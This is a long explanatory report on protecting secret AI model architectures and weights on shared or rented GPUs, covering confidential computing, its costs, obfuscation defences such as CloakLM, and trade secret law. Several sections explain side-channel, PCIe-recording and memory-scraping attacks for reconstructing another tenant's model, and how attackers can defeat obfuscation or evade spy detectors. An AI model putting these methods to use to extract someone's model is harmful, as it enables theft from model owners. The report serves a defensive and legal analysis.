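Normally the GPU can't read the confidential virtual machine's memory, so the two exchange data through a shared staging area called a bounce buffer. Anyone on the host can see the buffer, but its data is encrypted. The same data is encrypted differently each time it is sent, and a tag on each message makes tampering detectable. Blackwell GPUs can also encrypt the link directly, without the buffer, if the CPU supports it.

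Firewalls on the GPU stop the host and other GPUs from reading its protected memory. The mode also limits the server's management controller, a small separate computer that technicians use for repairs, to basic information about the GPU's health.

Encryption hides the contents of messages but generally not their timing or length. An operator could in principle still see when data crosses the PCIe link, and can certainly measure the server's power use. Gu, Valdez and colleagues say only that encryption makes it "more challenging" to reconstruct a model by watching the buses.

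### Memory, timers and timing attacks

Accounts differ on whether a model's weights are encrypted in GPU memory. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) say they are. Jain and colleagues say the GPU controls access to this memory but stores the weights unencrypted, because decrypting them on every pass would take too long. Gu, Valdez and colleagues agree with Jain's group, at least for the H100 they studied.

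The type of memory probably explains part of this. The H100 and B200 have high-bandwidth memory inside the chip's package, so an attacker would have to open the package, and probably destroy the chip, to reach it. The RTX PRO 6000 uses separate memory chips on the card, and NVIDIA says this GPU encrypts the data going to them. An owner worried about hardware probing should therefore ask which GPU the operator uses.

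Besides the performance counters, this mode turns off the CUDA timing function that Kim and colleagues used for their attack. Asad and Grunseid describe this as a deliberate protection against timing attacks, but NVIDIA's release notes list the function among those it may enable later, so owners shouldn't assume it will stay off. Asad and Grunseid got around its absence by using another clock on the GPU, which supports Kim and colleagues' prediction that attackers would find one.

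NVIDIA doesn't clearly promise protection from timing attacks by another tenant. Nertney and Mandakolathur list software attacks and basic physical attacks as threats that the mode covers, and exclude sophisticated physical attacks and denial of service. Their passage on side channels covers the management controller and a debugging port, but not a tenant who times their own work. A separate passage covers performance counters. In *Behind Bars*, Gu and colleagues interpret an NVIDIA paper on the technology as claiming to mitigate attacks through the cache, but that still leaves other kinds of timing attack.

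A tenant in this mode is safe from timing attacks inside the GPU mainly because nobody else is using it. That protection doesn't extend to the rest of the server. NVIDIA's August 2025 release added support for several confidential virtual machines on one server, each with its own GPU. Those tenants still compete for parts of the host, and encryption doesn't remove the resulting delays.

### Confidential computing with MIG

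When Gu and colleagues wrote *Behind Bars*, NVIDIA presented confidential computing for MIG instances as an official option but hadn't released a driver for it. The combination still appears to be unavailable, because the August 2025 release notes list only modes that assign whole GPUs to a virtual machine. According to the notes, MPS doesn't work with confidential computing, though NVIDIA may add support later.

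In the NVIDIA developer forum thread *MIG + Confidential Computing*, a user asked why the GPU would not enable both features and was told that the combination "is not currently supported". The user replied with a link to an NVIDIA page that seemed to advertise it. In another thread, *Multi-Tenant Support in NVIDIA Confidential Computing (CC) on a Single GPU*, a user noted that NVIDIA's first white paper included a case with several tenants on one GPU and that the newer one dropped it. Nobody in either thread reported a working setup.

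After the time-slicing attack, NVIDIA advised customers to use MIG or confidential computing. For now, tenants have to choose one or the other. The tenant in the earlier example can pay $1.29 an hour for a MIG partition whose contents the operator may be able to read, or $3 an hour for a whole GPU with confidential computing, which prevents the operator from reading them.

### What confidential computing costs

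Confidential computing mode slows jobs by anywhere from almost nothing to more than a third, depending on the software. Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, ran the same jobs on the same B200 server with the mode on and off. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) made a similar comparison for Mozilla on Google Cloud in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*.

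| Workload | GPU | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|
| 72-billion-parameter model on one GPU, adapted software | B200 | Under 1% in most tests |
| 8-billion-parameter model on one GPU, standard software | B200 | 34% to 39% |
| Large mixture-of-experts model on four GPUs, long answers | B200 | About 1.5% |
| The same model on eight GPUs, long answers | B200 | About 3% |
| The same model on eight GPUs, short answers | B200 | About 14% |
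| Training on eight GPUs | B200 | 10% to 13% |
| Mistral-7B on one GPU | H100 | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B on one GPU | H100 | 17.5% |

Wang and colleagues report the last two results as 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide the difference by the slower speed, which gives the extra capacity an owner needs to serve the same number of customers. They suggest planning for 15% to 25% extra.

The GPU calculates at nearly full speed in this mode, but sending it instructions takes longer. On a single B200, each kernel launch took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45. At 15.7 microseconds each, launching every kernel separately would take about 4 milliseconds per pass for the earlier 32-layer transformer and 16 milliseconds for the 128-layer one, while an H200 could read either model's weights in 2.7 milliseconds.

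Software can avoid most of this by recording a whole pass in advance and sending it to the GPU as a single bundle. In a synthetic test with about 181 launches per pass, confidential computing made each pass 2.41 times as long without bundling and 1.04 times as long with it. Bundling could also help with secrecy, since an operator watching the PCIe link should have fewer separate messages to count, but nobody appears to have tested that.

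The 34% to 39% loss occurred instead because, in confidential mode, the GPU has to wait while each new token is copied back to the CPU. Normally, the standard software makes this copy while the GPU starts on the next token. NVIDIA's patches move the copying to a separate worker, which removes nearly all of the delay on a single GPU.

With several GPUs, most of the performance loss comes from encrypting the traffic between them, which slowed direct transfers by 11% to 18%. In a model with its attention layers split over two GPUs, the loss grew from 9% to 14.5% as the prompts got longer. In a different model without this split, it fell from 11.1% to 1.9%. On Hopper, the eight-GPU mode doesn't encrypt NVLink traffic, but it gives all eight GPUs to one virtual machine, so no co-tenant shares the links.

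Loading a model also takes longer. In one test, the protection cut the transfer rate from CPU to GPU from 51.6 GB per second to 3.5. At those rates, the 12.9 GB of weights in the transformer examples would take 3.7 seconds to load instead of 0.25. The delay matters for a service that starts new copies all day, but hardly at all for one that runs for weeks.

On the H100, the first word of an answer also arrived 22% later for the smaller model and 28% later for the larger one. The larger model reached its limit sooner, at 0.84 requests per second instead of 1.01. An owner who tests the service only under light load could miss this.

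The B200 results show what a well-tuned system can achieve, and the H100 results are probably closer to what a customer gets without much tuning. The two studies used different software and models, so the gap between their results doesn't measure how much Blackwell improved on Hopper. In *Confidential AI Solutions*, NVIDIA promises near-native performance for whole racks of its newer Rubin GPUs.

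The throughput lost to confidential computing may not cost a small tenant any extra money. If confidential computing adds a fifth to the work, a model that uses 30% of a GPU needs about 36% of it. The tenant already has to pay for the whole chip, so the extra work uses capacity that would otherwise be idle. The tenant's customers still wait longer for answers.

### Attacks on confidential hardware

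In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on the CPU side. They placed a device between the processor and its DDR5 memory and recorded the encrypted traffic. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the researchers extracted secret keys from Intel's and AMD's trusted execution environments on fully updated machines, in some cases including the keys that sign attestation reports.

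SecurityWeek quotes the researchers as saying that the attack also breaks NVIDIA's attestation, because that attestation depends on the CPU. Someone with a stolen signing key could make an unprotected machine look protected. A model owner who trusted the attestation report would then send the model's decryption key to a machine that the operator could read.

Nertney and Mandakolathur list protection against devices inserted on PCIe and DDR memory connections as one of NVIDIA's goals. But NVIDIA relies on Intel or AMD to protect the CPU's memory, and neither promises to stop this attack. Intel (2025) said that the research didn't change its view that such physical attacks are out of scope, and AMD took the same position.

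A co-tenant can't carry out TEE.fail, because the attack requires physical access to the server. But it is a serious problem for a model owner who chose confidential computing because they distrust the operator. That owner needs some other assurance about who can open the machine, such as an independent audit of the data centre.

Researchers have also found many flaws in Intel's and AMD's technologies that don't involve NVIDIA's GPUs, and operators have to install firmware updates to fix them. Gu, Valdez and colleagues warn that an attacker who breaks into the confidential virtual machine could then use the known side channels on the GPU, because the attacker and the model would again share it. However, that attacker would have little need for a side channel, being already inside the machine that handles the model.

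### Detecting a spy

With a detector, an operator could leave high-overhead defences off until there were signs of an attack. Kim and colleagues describe earlier detectors for CPUs and GPUs that monitor counts of hardware events. A spy that repeatedly fills a cache and checks what the victim has evicted causes an unusual number of cache misses, which these counts can reveal.

Such a detector would probably miss their own spy program, which barely uses the caches. They suggest looking for a program that repeatedly launches the same tiny kernel for the same length of time, since ordinary programs rarely do. They haven't built this detector, and a spy program could avoid it by varying its kernels.

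An operator could also watch for a spy's effect on other tenants. On a time-sliced GPU, a persistent slowdown like the one in *PolicySniff* is a useful warning, though a legitimate tenant can cause one too. This check would miss the spies that worked across MIG instances if they barely slowed the victim.

False alarms are likely to be a problem. Suppose a cluster runs 10,000 jobs a day and one of them is an attempt to spy on another customer's model. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of harmless jobs would produce about 100 false alarms for every real attempt, even if it never missed one. An operator could use such a detector to move suspicious jobs to another GPU, but couldn't fairly accuse a customer based on its alerts.

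Detection and confidential computing also get in each other's way. The mode turns off the counters that a detector would read.

### Practice in shared clusters

Companies that share GPUs between their own teams usually protect sensitive work by running it on separate machines. The *Application Container Security Guide* (2017) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends putting containers with the same purpose, sensitivity and exposure to threats on the same host. For a secret model, that means reserving a group of machines where only trusted teams can run programs, while everyone else shares the rest.

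In Kubernetes, an administrator can mark machines so that only approved jobs run on them, and limit who may approve a job. The administrator can also divide a cluster into namespaces, which give each team its own names and permissions but don't divide the hardware. Kubernetes normally assigns whole GPUs to containers, but once an administrator turns on time slicing, containers from different namespaces can share a GPU.

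Operators should also limit who can profile GPUs. Even Baseline, the moderate Kubernetes security profile for containers, forbids the extra privileges that a container needs to read GPU counters. If operators enforce it on the shared machines and keep a few separate machines for profiling, developers can tune their models without watching anyone else's. The owner of a secret model should profile it on a GPU that no other team is using.

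A company that doesn't want its cluster administrators to see the model can combine confidential GPUs with Kata Containers, which run each group of containers in its own small virtual machine. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for its Confidential Containers Reference Architecture describe this design, and NVIDIA says one purpose is to protect "model intellectual property" on untrusted infrastructure. The administrators can still start and stop the work, but they shouldn't be able to read it.

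Cloud companies mostly advise customers to run sensitive work with stronger separation. Google Cloud, for example, offers a confidential GPU machine with a single H100 that the customer doesn't share.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research institute RAND, gives the most detailed advice on protecting AI models. It recommends using confidential computing while a model is in use, keeping few copies of the weights, and limiting how many people can access them. These measures also help protect an architecture, but more people usually need to know a design than need to handle the weights. Engineers who never touch the weights may still read the code that defines the layers, so an enterprise has to restrict access to its code and saved profiles as well as to its GPUs.

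## Tests of the defences open to model owners

A model owner who rents a GPU can change the model and the software that runs it, but not the chip or its scheduler. Researchers have used such changes to disguise a network's layers and to scatter its weights across memory. Most of their tests used attackers who didn't know about the defence. When one team gave the attacker a copy of the disguising tool, the attacker undid most of the disguise.

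### Disguising the layers

*Security Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposed adding layers at random places and splitting one path through a network into several, to confuse an attacker who tracks function calls through a cache. In *NeurObfuscator* (2021), Li, He and colleagues turned this idea into an automatic tool for GPUs that changes how a network runs without changing its output.

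The tool makes eight kinds of alteration. Four of them hide the sequence of layers:

| Alteration | Extra time for that layer |
|---|---|
| Run separately the steps that a compiler would merge | 14% to 15% |
| Split the layer into two or four smaller ones and join the results | 21% to 49% |
| Add a layer that passes its input on unchanged | 39% to 89% |
| Add a layer whose weights are all zero, and add its output to the existing result | 70% to 130% |

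The other four hide a layer's size. The tool can duplicate some of the layer's outputs, pad its filters with zeros, add zeros to its results, or divide the same calculation differently among the GPU's threads.

Applying these changes everywhere would make the network very slow, so the owner sets a time budget and the tool searches for the best combination within it. It starts by testing 16 random combinations. It then keeps the better half, mixes and randomly changes them, and repeats this for about 20 rounds.

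The tool scores each combination by the attacker's layer error rate:

layer error rate = edits needed to correct the attacker's answer / number of layers in the original

An edit inserts, removes or replaces one layer. If a network has four layers and the attacker finds all four plus one that doesn't exist, the rate is 1/4, or 0.25.

Attackers with full counter readings had error rates close to zero on unaltered networks. When allowed to add up to 2% to the running time, the tool raised the error rate for ResNet-18, an image model, to 2.44, or 44 edits for 18 layers. In a separate test, also with 2% more running time, the attacker read a layer with 64 inputs and 128 outputs as having 207 inputs and 93 outputs.

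An error rate of 2.44 doesn't show whether the attacker failed to recover the design or recovered it along with many false layers. An attacker who named no layers would score 1, while one who listed all 18 real layers in the right order, plus 44 false ones, would score 2.44. Someone who knows how the tool produces the false layers may be able to remove them.

The simulated attackers had exact readings for every kernel from Nsight Compute, far more than a co-tenant can normally get. But they were at a disadvantage because they had trained only on unaltered networks, and the search picked the alterations that confused those same attackers most.

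### When the attacker has the tool

*NeuroUnlock* (Ahmadi, Alrahis and colleagues, 2022) tested an attacker who also has NeurObfuscator. The attacker runs it on many random networks to produce pairs of original and disguised designs. The attacker then trains a translation model, of the kind used for human languages, on these pairs to turn a disguised sequence back into the original.

On 200 disguised networks, this cut the average error rate from 0.62 to 0.20, or from about six mistakes to two in a ten-layer network. When the researchers trained a network from one recovered design, its accuracy was only 1.4% below the original's.

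They also proposed a replacement, ReDLock, which chooses alterations at random to leave less of a pattern to learn. It makes 20 disguised versions of a network and keeps the one that confuses the attacker most. In *DNN-Alias*, Ahmadi, Alrahis and colleagues (2023) tried to make all of a network's layers look alike. Their tool searches for alterations that reduce the differences between kernels in running time and memory traffic.

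The table gives average error rates for small image networks such as VGG-11 and ResNet-20.

| Defence | Running time | Error rate, ordinary attacker | Error rate with NeuroUnlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Normal | 0.05 | |
| NeurObfuscator | 1.37 times normal | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| ReDLock | About twice normal | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| DNN-Alias | Budget of 1.2 or 1.6 times normal | 1.8 | 0.9 |

ReDLock resists NeuroUnlock much better than NeurObfuscator does, but it doubles the time a model takes to answer, which few owners would accept. DNN-Alias does best, though its score of 0.9 is just short of 1, the level its developers treat as secure. They don't say whether they retrained NeuroUnlock on networks disguised by DNN-Alias. If they didn't, retraining would probably make the attack more effective. DNN-Alias also left the layers far from identical. In ResNet-20, it reduced the spread in kernel running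 times by only 32%.

A disguise can fail even if the attacker never removes it. Zhou, Ren and Xu (2022) point out in *ObfuNAS* that a rival can train the disguised design, which may perform better than the original. In their example, the original reached 77.2% accuracy on a standard image dataset, while a disguise chosen only to differ from it reached 93.02%.

Zhou and colleagues' own tool looks for disguises that train badly. On two of the three collections of designs tested, a rival who copied the disguised design lost 0.7 to 2.6 percentage points of accuracy. On the third, AlphaNet, the difference was close to zero, and a few of the disguised designs did slightly better than the originals. Zhou and colleagues argue that even one point matters to people who search for new architectures, but a rival might still find the copied design worth using.

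These studies all used image networks. For a language model, consider the earlier transformer with 32 layers of width 4096. A transformer adds each layer's output to its input, so an extra layer with zeros in the right matrices changes nothing. Four such layers would add 12.5% to the model's memory use and running time. An observer who counted the repeats would then find 36 layers and 7.25 billion parameters, and would calculate

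d = √(7.25 billion / (12 × 36)) ≈ 4096.

The width is still right, but the depth is too high by four. A rival who built that model would get a slightly larger version of the original, which would probably work about as well.

### Fewer kernels and decoy work

Gu and colleagues suggest two defences a model owner could use against an attacker who detects kernel launches across MIG partitions. They describe the drawbacks of both but didn't test either.

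An owner can merge kernels into fewer, longer ones, so a spy has fewer launches to detect. Gu and colleagues warn that this takes substantial engineering, especially if the model relies on closed libraries built from short kernels.

Merging kernels hides a model's depth only if the owner merges across layers. The 32-layer transformer launches about 256 kernels per pass. If the owner merges each layer into one kernel, the pass has 32 launches, and a spy who could count them would know the number of layers. Merging the whole pass into one kernel would leave a spy little to measure beyond the pass's total duration. It would also remove the short idle gaps that could help a spy on a time-sliced GPU tell a deep model from a shallow one.

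The other suggestion is to run decoy work by renting a second partition on the same GPU and issuing memory barriers there at random, since memory barriers cause the leak. At the earlier price of $3 an hour for a whole GPU, a tenant with three sevenths pays $1.29 an hour, and one more seventh would add $0.43, raising the bill by a third. The owner could instead put the barriers into the model's own code, but Gu and colleagues expect this to slow the model considerably, because barriers delay reads much more in their own partition than in others.

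In tests with other tenants, one neighbour launching 3,000 kernels a second cut the covert channel's capacity by 38%, and a second such neighbour raised the cut only to 51%. The 32-layer model would launch about 24,000 kernels a second on a quarter of an H100-class GPU, so a decoy would probably have to be much busier than these neighbours to hide it. Heavy use of barriers would also affect everyone else on the GPU. In one test, continuous barriers in one partition slowed reads in another by up to 3.2%.

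### The Hermes attack

Some owners worry less about co-tenants than about people who can open the server. *Hermes Attack* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2020; published at USENIX Security 2021) considers a company that sells its model installed on a machine in the customer's building. The customer wants to copy the model and stop paying the licence fee.

The attacker records the traffic on the PCIe link. Only 1% to 2% of the packets are useful, and these contain the weights, the kernels' code and the commands that launch the kernels. The attacker learns which code belongs to which type of layer by running known models beforehand, then reads the layers' settings and the addresses of their weights from the launch commands.

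Zhu and colleagues fully reconstructed three small image models, including their weights, on each of three NVIDIA GPUs. They needed a recording of only one image being processed, and the reconstruction took between 5 and 17 minutes. Every copy had exactly the same accuracy as its original.

The models were tiny by current standards. The recording device's 8 GB of memory wasn't quite enough for a 500 MB model because other traffic also took up space. Zhu and colleagues expected a device with more memory, or several partial recordings, to solve this.

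The direct remedy is to encrypt the link, as confidential computing does and *DeepSteal* (2021) suggests. Zhu and colleagues thought scrambling the data would make the attack harder but wouldn't stop it. They also considered sending false commands from a second program, but found that an attacker could filter these out because each program uses its own channel to the GPU.

### CloakLM

CloakLM, which Jain and colleagues published in June 2026, is a software defence for owners who don't have confidential computing or want something in addition to it. It is meant to stop someone who obtains raw data from the PCIe link or the GPU's memory from putting the model back together. It works in three ways:

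- It fills unused capacity on the PCIe link with harmless traffic, which slows copying and makes recordings harder to interpret.
- It loads the model's layers in random order and gives them shuffled addresses.
- It scatters the weights across the GPU's physical memory in pages of 2 MB, and can move them again while the model is running.

The model's kernels don't need to change, because they use virtual addresses.

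Jain and colleagues added about 300 lines of code to PyTorch and vLLM, a popular program for serving language models, and tested the changes on NVIDIA L40S GPUs.

| | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Qwen 3, 14 billion | Qwen 3 mixture of experts, 30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address ranges stored in contiguous memory, normally | 91.4% | 95.6% | Not reported |
| The same with CloakLM | 2.4% | 1.6% | Not reported |
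| Extra loading time from the added traffic | 9.1 seconds | 16.1 seconds | 35.5 seconds |
| Time to shuffle the pages once | 1.6 seconds | 1.6 seconds on one GPU, 2.8 on two | 2.95 seconds on two GPUs |

After loading, the models answered as fast as before. Shuffling the pages again during use adds time, which Jain and colleagues call negligible if the shuffle happens once every 1,000 passes. That may be optimistic for a small model. If a pass takes 20 milliseconds, 1,000 passes take 20 seconds, and a 1.6-second shuffle would add 8%. Requests that arrived during the shuffle might also have to wait. An owner worried about a single theft of the memory's contents can avoid these delays by shuffling only once, at startup.

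The researchers tested CloakLM's scattered pages against an attacker who had a copy of the GPU's memory, knew the model's architecture and had one correct answer to check against. The attacker joined neighbouring pages into segments and tried different orders until the model gave the right answer. Without CloakLM, the attack recovered 11 GB of weights, or 16 layers of a Llama model, in about eight hours. With CloakLM, it could not recover even 64 MB in the same time.

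A 64 MB model fills 32 pages, which can be arranged in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ orders, but a thief wouldn't have to try them all. Pages from the same matrix may have similar statistics, which could help the thief group them. If the model was retrained from a public one, the thief could also compare each page with the public weights. Nobody appears to have tested CloakLM against either method.

The GPU's address tables record where every page is. Jain and colleagues assume that attackers cannot read them, but *GPUBreach* worked by corrupting such tables. An attacker who can do that could probably also read the tables and put the pages back in order.

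The test against Hermes is weaker. Jain and colleagues didn't have a recording device, so they logged the transfers in software and simulated the traffic. The target model was a small network that sorts images into two groups. Shuffling the layers' addresses cut the stolen copy's accuracy from about 90% to about 50%, which is no better than chance.

The simulation covered data transfers but doesn't seem to have included the launch commands that Hermes also read. Those commands contain the addresses of the weights in the order the model uses them, so an attacker could use them to undo the shuffling. Jain and colleagues reply that modern serving software bundles all the launches in a pass, leaving no separate ones to observe. However, the GPU presumably still has to receive that bundle once, and a patient attacker could wait for it.

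The added traffic on the PCIe link increased the time needed to copy 48 GB from about 45 seconds to more than 8 minutes. This gives an operator more time to notice a theft, but a thief still has enough time to copy a model that stays in memory for weeks.

CloakLM does little against a co-tenant. It doesn't change the order of the kernels or the sizes of the matrices, so the delays a co-tenant can measure should stay much the same. Scattering the pages does break up the repeating pattern that, in a plain copy of the memory, could reveal the number of layers, but the total size of the weights remains visible. Jain and colleagues don't try to hide the architecture, since they assume the attacker already knows it. They describe their goal as "cost imposition, not secrecy" and expect determined attackers to find ways around the defence eventually.

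*Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) examines systems that scramble a model's data with secret keys before sending it to an untrusted GPU. It finds that changing the keys more often can make the model easier to extract, perhaps because each new key gives the attacker another view of the same weights. This result may not apply to CloakLM, which moves pages without changing their contents, but an owner shouldn't assume that more shuffling is always safer.

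### How attackers adapt

NeuroUnlock, the clearest example here of an attack adapted to a defence, greatly reduced the protection that NeurObfuscator had seemed to offer. A realistic test should let attackers practise on the defence, because most tools for disguising networks are public and even a private one may use the same few techniques.

Adapting can take little time when the attacker only wants to identify a public model. In *InferNet*, recording a new model for the attacker's list took about a minute, so recording 20 disguised versions of each of its 90 models would take about 30 hours, plus the time to create the disguises.

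Random delay is an even weaker defence, because an attacker can remove much of its effect by averaging repeated measurements. Suppose a kernel takes 100 microseconds in one design and 110 in another. The owner adds a random delay to each run, with a standard deviation of 50 microseconds. A single measurement then says almost nothing about which design is running. But if the delays are independent, the noise in the average of n runs is

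50 / √n microseconds.

| Runs averaged | Remaining noise | Difference between the designs, relative to the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 microseconds | 0.2 |
| 100 | 5 microseconds | 2 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 microseconds | 20 |

Averaging 100 runs cuts the noise tenfold, and a model that runs 100 times a second completes them in one second. After 10,000 runs, which take less than two minutes, the two designs are easy to tell apart.

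This brief protection nearly doubles the kernel's running time. A delay chosen uniformly at random between 0 and 173 microseconds has the required spread, but it adds about 87 microseconds on average. To cancel the benefit an attacker gets from 100 runs, the owner would have to make the delays ten times as long.

To average out random delays across recordings, the attacker needs to know the average delay, which they could learn by running the same defence on their own models. They also have to line up the recordings, which gets harder as random delays accumulate over a pass. A secret delay that stayed the same on every run wouldn't average out.

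Real measurements show the same effect. When Gu and colleagues timed ordinary memory reads in one MIG partition, individual readings with and without a busy neighbour overlapped, but averages of 1,000 readings differed clearly. Noise also doesn't easily stop trained classifiers. In DeepSniffer, an earlier attack that *NeuroUnlock* cites, random noise of 5% to 30% raised the layer error rate only from 0.08 to 0.16.

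An owner can avoid the averaging problem by making the signal constant instead of random. For example, the 32-layer transformer could launch 768 empty kernels per pass, for a constant total of 1,024, the same as the 128-layer one. More measurements wouldn't reveal a different count. But if each launch left the GPU idle for a microsecond, every pass would take about a quarter longer. An observer with precise timing might also still recognise the empty kernels because they finish quickly.

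## What statutes and courts require of the owner

Trade secret law requires the owner to take reasonable measures to keep an architecture secret. Those measures don't have to hide it from every observer, and no defence tested so far does. If a rival learns the design anyway, a court will also ask whether the rival used improper means. No court appears to have decided whether timing another tenant's workload on a shared GPU is improper.

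### The test in the United States

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets the owner of a trade secret sue in federal court, and almost every state has a similar law. The U.S. Code defines the federal terms in *§1839. Definitions* (2021). A trade secret must have value because it is secret, and its owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. Information that rivals can readily work out by proper means doesn't qualify. The owner also has to show that someone acquired, used or disclosed the secret wrongfully, for example by improper means or in breach of a duty of secrecy.

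Improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation and "espionage through electronic or other means". They exclude reverse engineering, independent derivation and any other lawful way of acquiring the information.

Acquiring the secret is enough for liability if the person knew, or had reason to know, that the means were improper. A co-tenant who obtained a design by spying could therefore be liable without building the model. So could a company that bought the design from the spy knowing where it came from.

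Until 2016, federal trade secret status depended partly on whether "the public" knew the information. The test is now whether people who could profit from the information know it, which is harder for AI companies to meet. A design that every specialist at rival laboratories knows isn't a secret, even if nobody else has heard of it.

The law defines a trade secret partly by the reasonable measures its owner takes to protect it, so an owner who fails to take them has no trade secret and no claim against anyone, however the information got out. Steinmeyer (2019) describes how a judge applied this rule to an Illinois manufacturer of grinding wheels in *Abrasic 90 v. Weldcote Metals*, holding that even valuable information doesn't qualify if its owner didn't make reasonable efforts to protect it.

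### The owner or the person in control

Most other countries follow the TRIPS agreement, the World Trade Organization's intellectual property treaty. Its Article 39 also requires secrecy, value and reasonable steps, but the steps must be taken by "the person lawfully in control of the information". The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) uses the same words. The US statute instead requires them of the "owner", meaning whoever holds rightful title to the secret or a licence in it.

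The law firm Sterne Kessler argued in June 2026 that this difference matters when the secret is stored in someone else's data centre. A court applying the US wording would examine the owner's contracts, access policies and monitoring, while a court applying the control test might also examine what the operator did.

If an operator promises isolation but opens the performance counters to every tenant without telling anyone, a US owner could cite the promise. A European owner might be held responsible for the operator's settings, so Sterne Kessler advises companies to audit the operator as well as sign a contract with it.

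That is the firm's reading, and the directive doesn't say that a cloud operator controls its customers' secrets. A court could decide that the operator only supplies the machine and that the model owner remains in control because it can delete or move the model. Confidential computing would strengthen that position, since it is hard to argue that an operator controls the contents of a model it can't read.

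Some US states also let a company sue over a trade secret that it lawfully possesses but does not own. Sterne Kessler cites two appeals court rulings to this effect, *DTM Research v. AT&T* (2001) on Maryland's law and *Advanced Fluid Systems v. Huber* (2020) on Pennsylvania's. This could help a company that serves another firm's model. However, when two parties possess the secret, courts may ask whether both protected it.

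### When an architecture qualifies

The US trade secret statute covers designs, methods and code, so a model architecture can qualify. In Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, trade secret lawyer Sarah Tishler says that model weights and training methods "comfortably satisfy" the test for a trade secret, as machine-learning architectures have for years. She cites legal scholarship for this rather than a ruling about a particular architecture.

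Published designs don't qualify as trade secrets. The transformer with 32 layers of width 4096 follows the standard form, so its owner would struggle to call it a secret. An unusual combination of published parts might qualify, because TRIPS and the EU directive protect information that isn't generally known "in the precise configuration and assembly of its components". If a company mixes two known kinds of attention in an order nobody has published, that order could be the secret. The owner would need evidence that the order has value, such as tests showing that the model is cheaper or more accurate than one with an ordinary arrangement.

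A company can publish part of a design and keep the rest secret. In *Rockwell Graphic Systems v. DEV Industries* (1991), a maker of printing presses gave its customers drawings of how the parts fitted together, but not the drawings needed to manufacture each part. In the judgment, which WIPO republishes, the court treated it as obvious that releasing some documents doesn't end the secrecy of others. An AI company could similarly announce that it uses a mixture-of-experts model and withhold the number and size of the experts.

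Whether a detail is readily ascertainable can change with the product. Anyone could once cheaply find the widths of some OpenAI models through the public interface, so those widths were hardly secret then, provided a court considered the queries proper. OpenAI has since changed the interface, so it has a better claim to protection for the width of a newer model.

An owner has a weaker trade secret claim over its choice of a public base model, and some licences remove the secrecy by requiring products to name the model. Most side-channel experiments identified public models, so the leaks they demonstrated would often expose information that a court might not protect.

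### Aerial photographs of an unfinished plant

The closest precedent for a co-tenant who watches its neighbour is a case about aerial photography. In 1969, an undisclosed client hired photographers Rolfe and Gary Christopher to photograph a methanol plant that DuPont was building in Beaumont, Texas. They took 16 pictures from the air. The plant had no roof yet, and DuPont said a skilled person could work out its secret process from the pictures.

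The photographers replied that they had flown in public airspace, broken no aviation rule and betrayed no confidence, but a federal appeals court let DuPont's case proceed. Judge Goldberg (1970), in *E.I. duPont deNemours & Company, Inc. v. Rolfe Christopher et al*, wrote that spying can be improper without trespass or any other illegal act. He reasoned that a roof over the construction site would have been enormously expensive, and that the law shouldn't require an "impenetrable fortress".

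A tenant who spies on another through a shared GPU is in much the same position as the photographers. The tenant runs their own kernels and reads their own clock, but does so to work out a secret process from what happens to be exposed. Goldberg quoted a standard summary of American law that lists eavesdropping and telephone tapping as improper means, and a program written to time a neighbour's work is more like those than like ordinary use of a GPU.

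*Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020) extended the comparison to computers. The defendants' program collected more than 43 million insurance quotes from a public website in four days. Beck Reed Riden's article quotes the appeals court's view that this, like aerial photography, may be improper, even though anyone could look up a few quotes by hand.

The ruling helps a model owner answer the argument that each of the spy's measurements was allowed. The comparison is imperfect because the website's owner expected people to make requests by hand, whereas GPU programs routinely launch kernels thousands of times a second. A large number of measurements therefore wouldn't look unusual, and the model owner would need evidence of the spy's purpose, such as code that classifies a neighbour's delays.

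### The freedom to observe

Goldberg also allowed competitors to watch each other to some extent. He wrote that owners may have to build ordinary fences and roofs, and that not everything out of plain view is protected. He condemned devious methods where "countervailing defenses are not reasonably available" to the owner. *Aerial Photography Is an Improper Means of Acquiring a Trade Secret*, a case note on the decision, includes that condition in its summary of the rule.

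A model owner can usually defend itself by renting a whole GPU from the cloud provider. In the earlier example, a tenant who used 30% of a GPU paid about $18,400 a year for the idle remainder. That is a small expense for a company that spent millions of dollars finding its design, but it could be too much for a small company that hosts dozens of experimental models.

A spy might also call the work reverse engineering. The American Bar Association's *Reverse Engineering* (2017) describes this as examining an item to discover how it works, and says every state's trade secret law permits it. In *Rockwell*, Judge Richard Posner suggested that the law allows reverse engineering because it uses technical skills that society wants to encourage, and because people should be free to take apart a product they have bought.

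Spying through a side channel takes skill, but the co-tenant has paid only for time on a GPU, not for the neighbour's model. It may presumably study that GPU. Zhang and colleagues were reverse engineering a product when they worked out the structure of NVIDIA's undocumented translation caches. Using the same knowledge to infer another tenant's model architecture is harder to defend on Posner's reasoning.

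The EU directive makes this distinction more clearly. It allows people to observe, study and test a product that is available to the public or lawfully in their possession. A model running in another tenant's program is neither. If its owner also sells access to it online, a rival could call the service a public product, but that argument better supports querying the service than timing its GPU. Where no specific rule applies, a European court would ask whether the conduct was contrary to "honest commercial practices".

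A co-tenant who deliberately wrote a spy program would probably lose against an owner who had taken ordinary precautions. The co-tenant's best argument is that the owner ignored an easy defence. A tenant who merely noticed that its jobs had slowed down would face little risk of liability. These predictions rest on analogy, since neither *Christopher* nor *Compulife* concerned a shared processor.

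### Cloud contracts and computer-misuse law

Cloud terms of service generally forbid customers from attacking each other, but a ban on breaking security may not clearly cover a program that times itself. The contract is also between the spying customer and the cloud operator, so the model owner may be unable to enforce it.

Breaking such a contract may matter more in Europe than in the United States. The US statute lists breach of a duty "to maintain secrecy" among improper means, and a rule against measuring other tenants isn't obviously such a duty. Tishler considers it an open question whether breaching terms of service can make reverse engineering improper.

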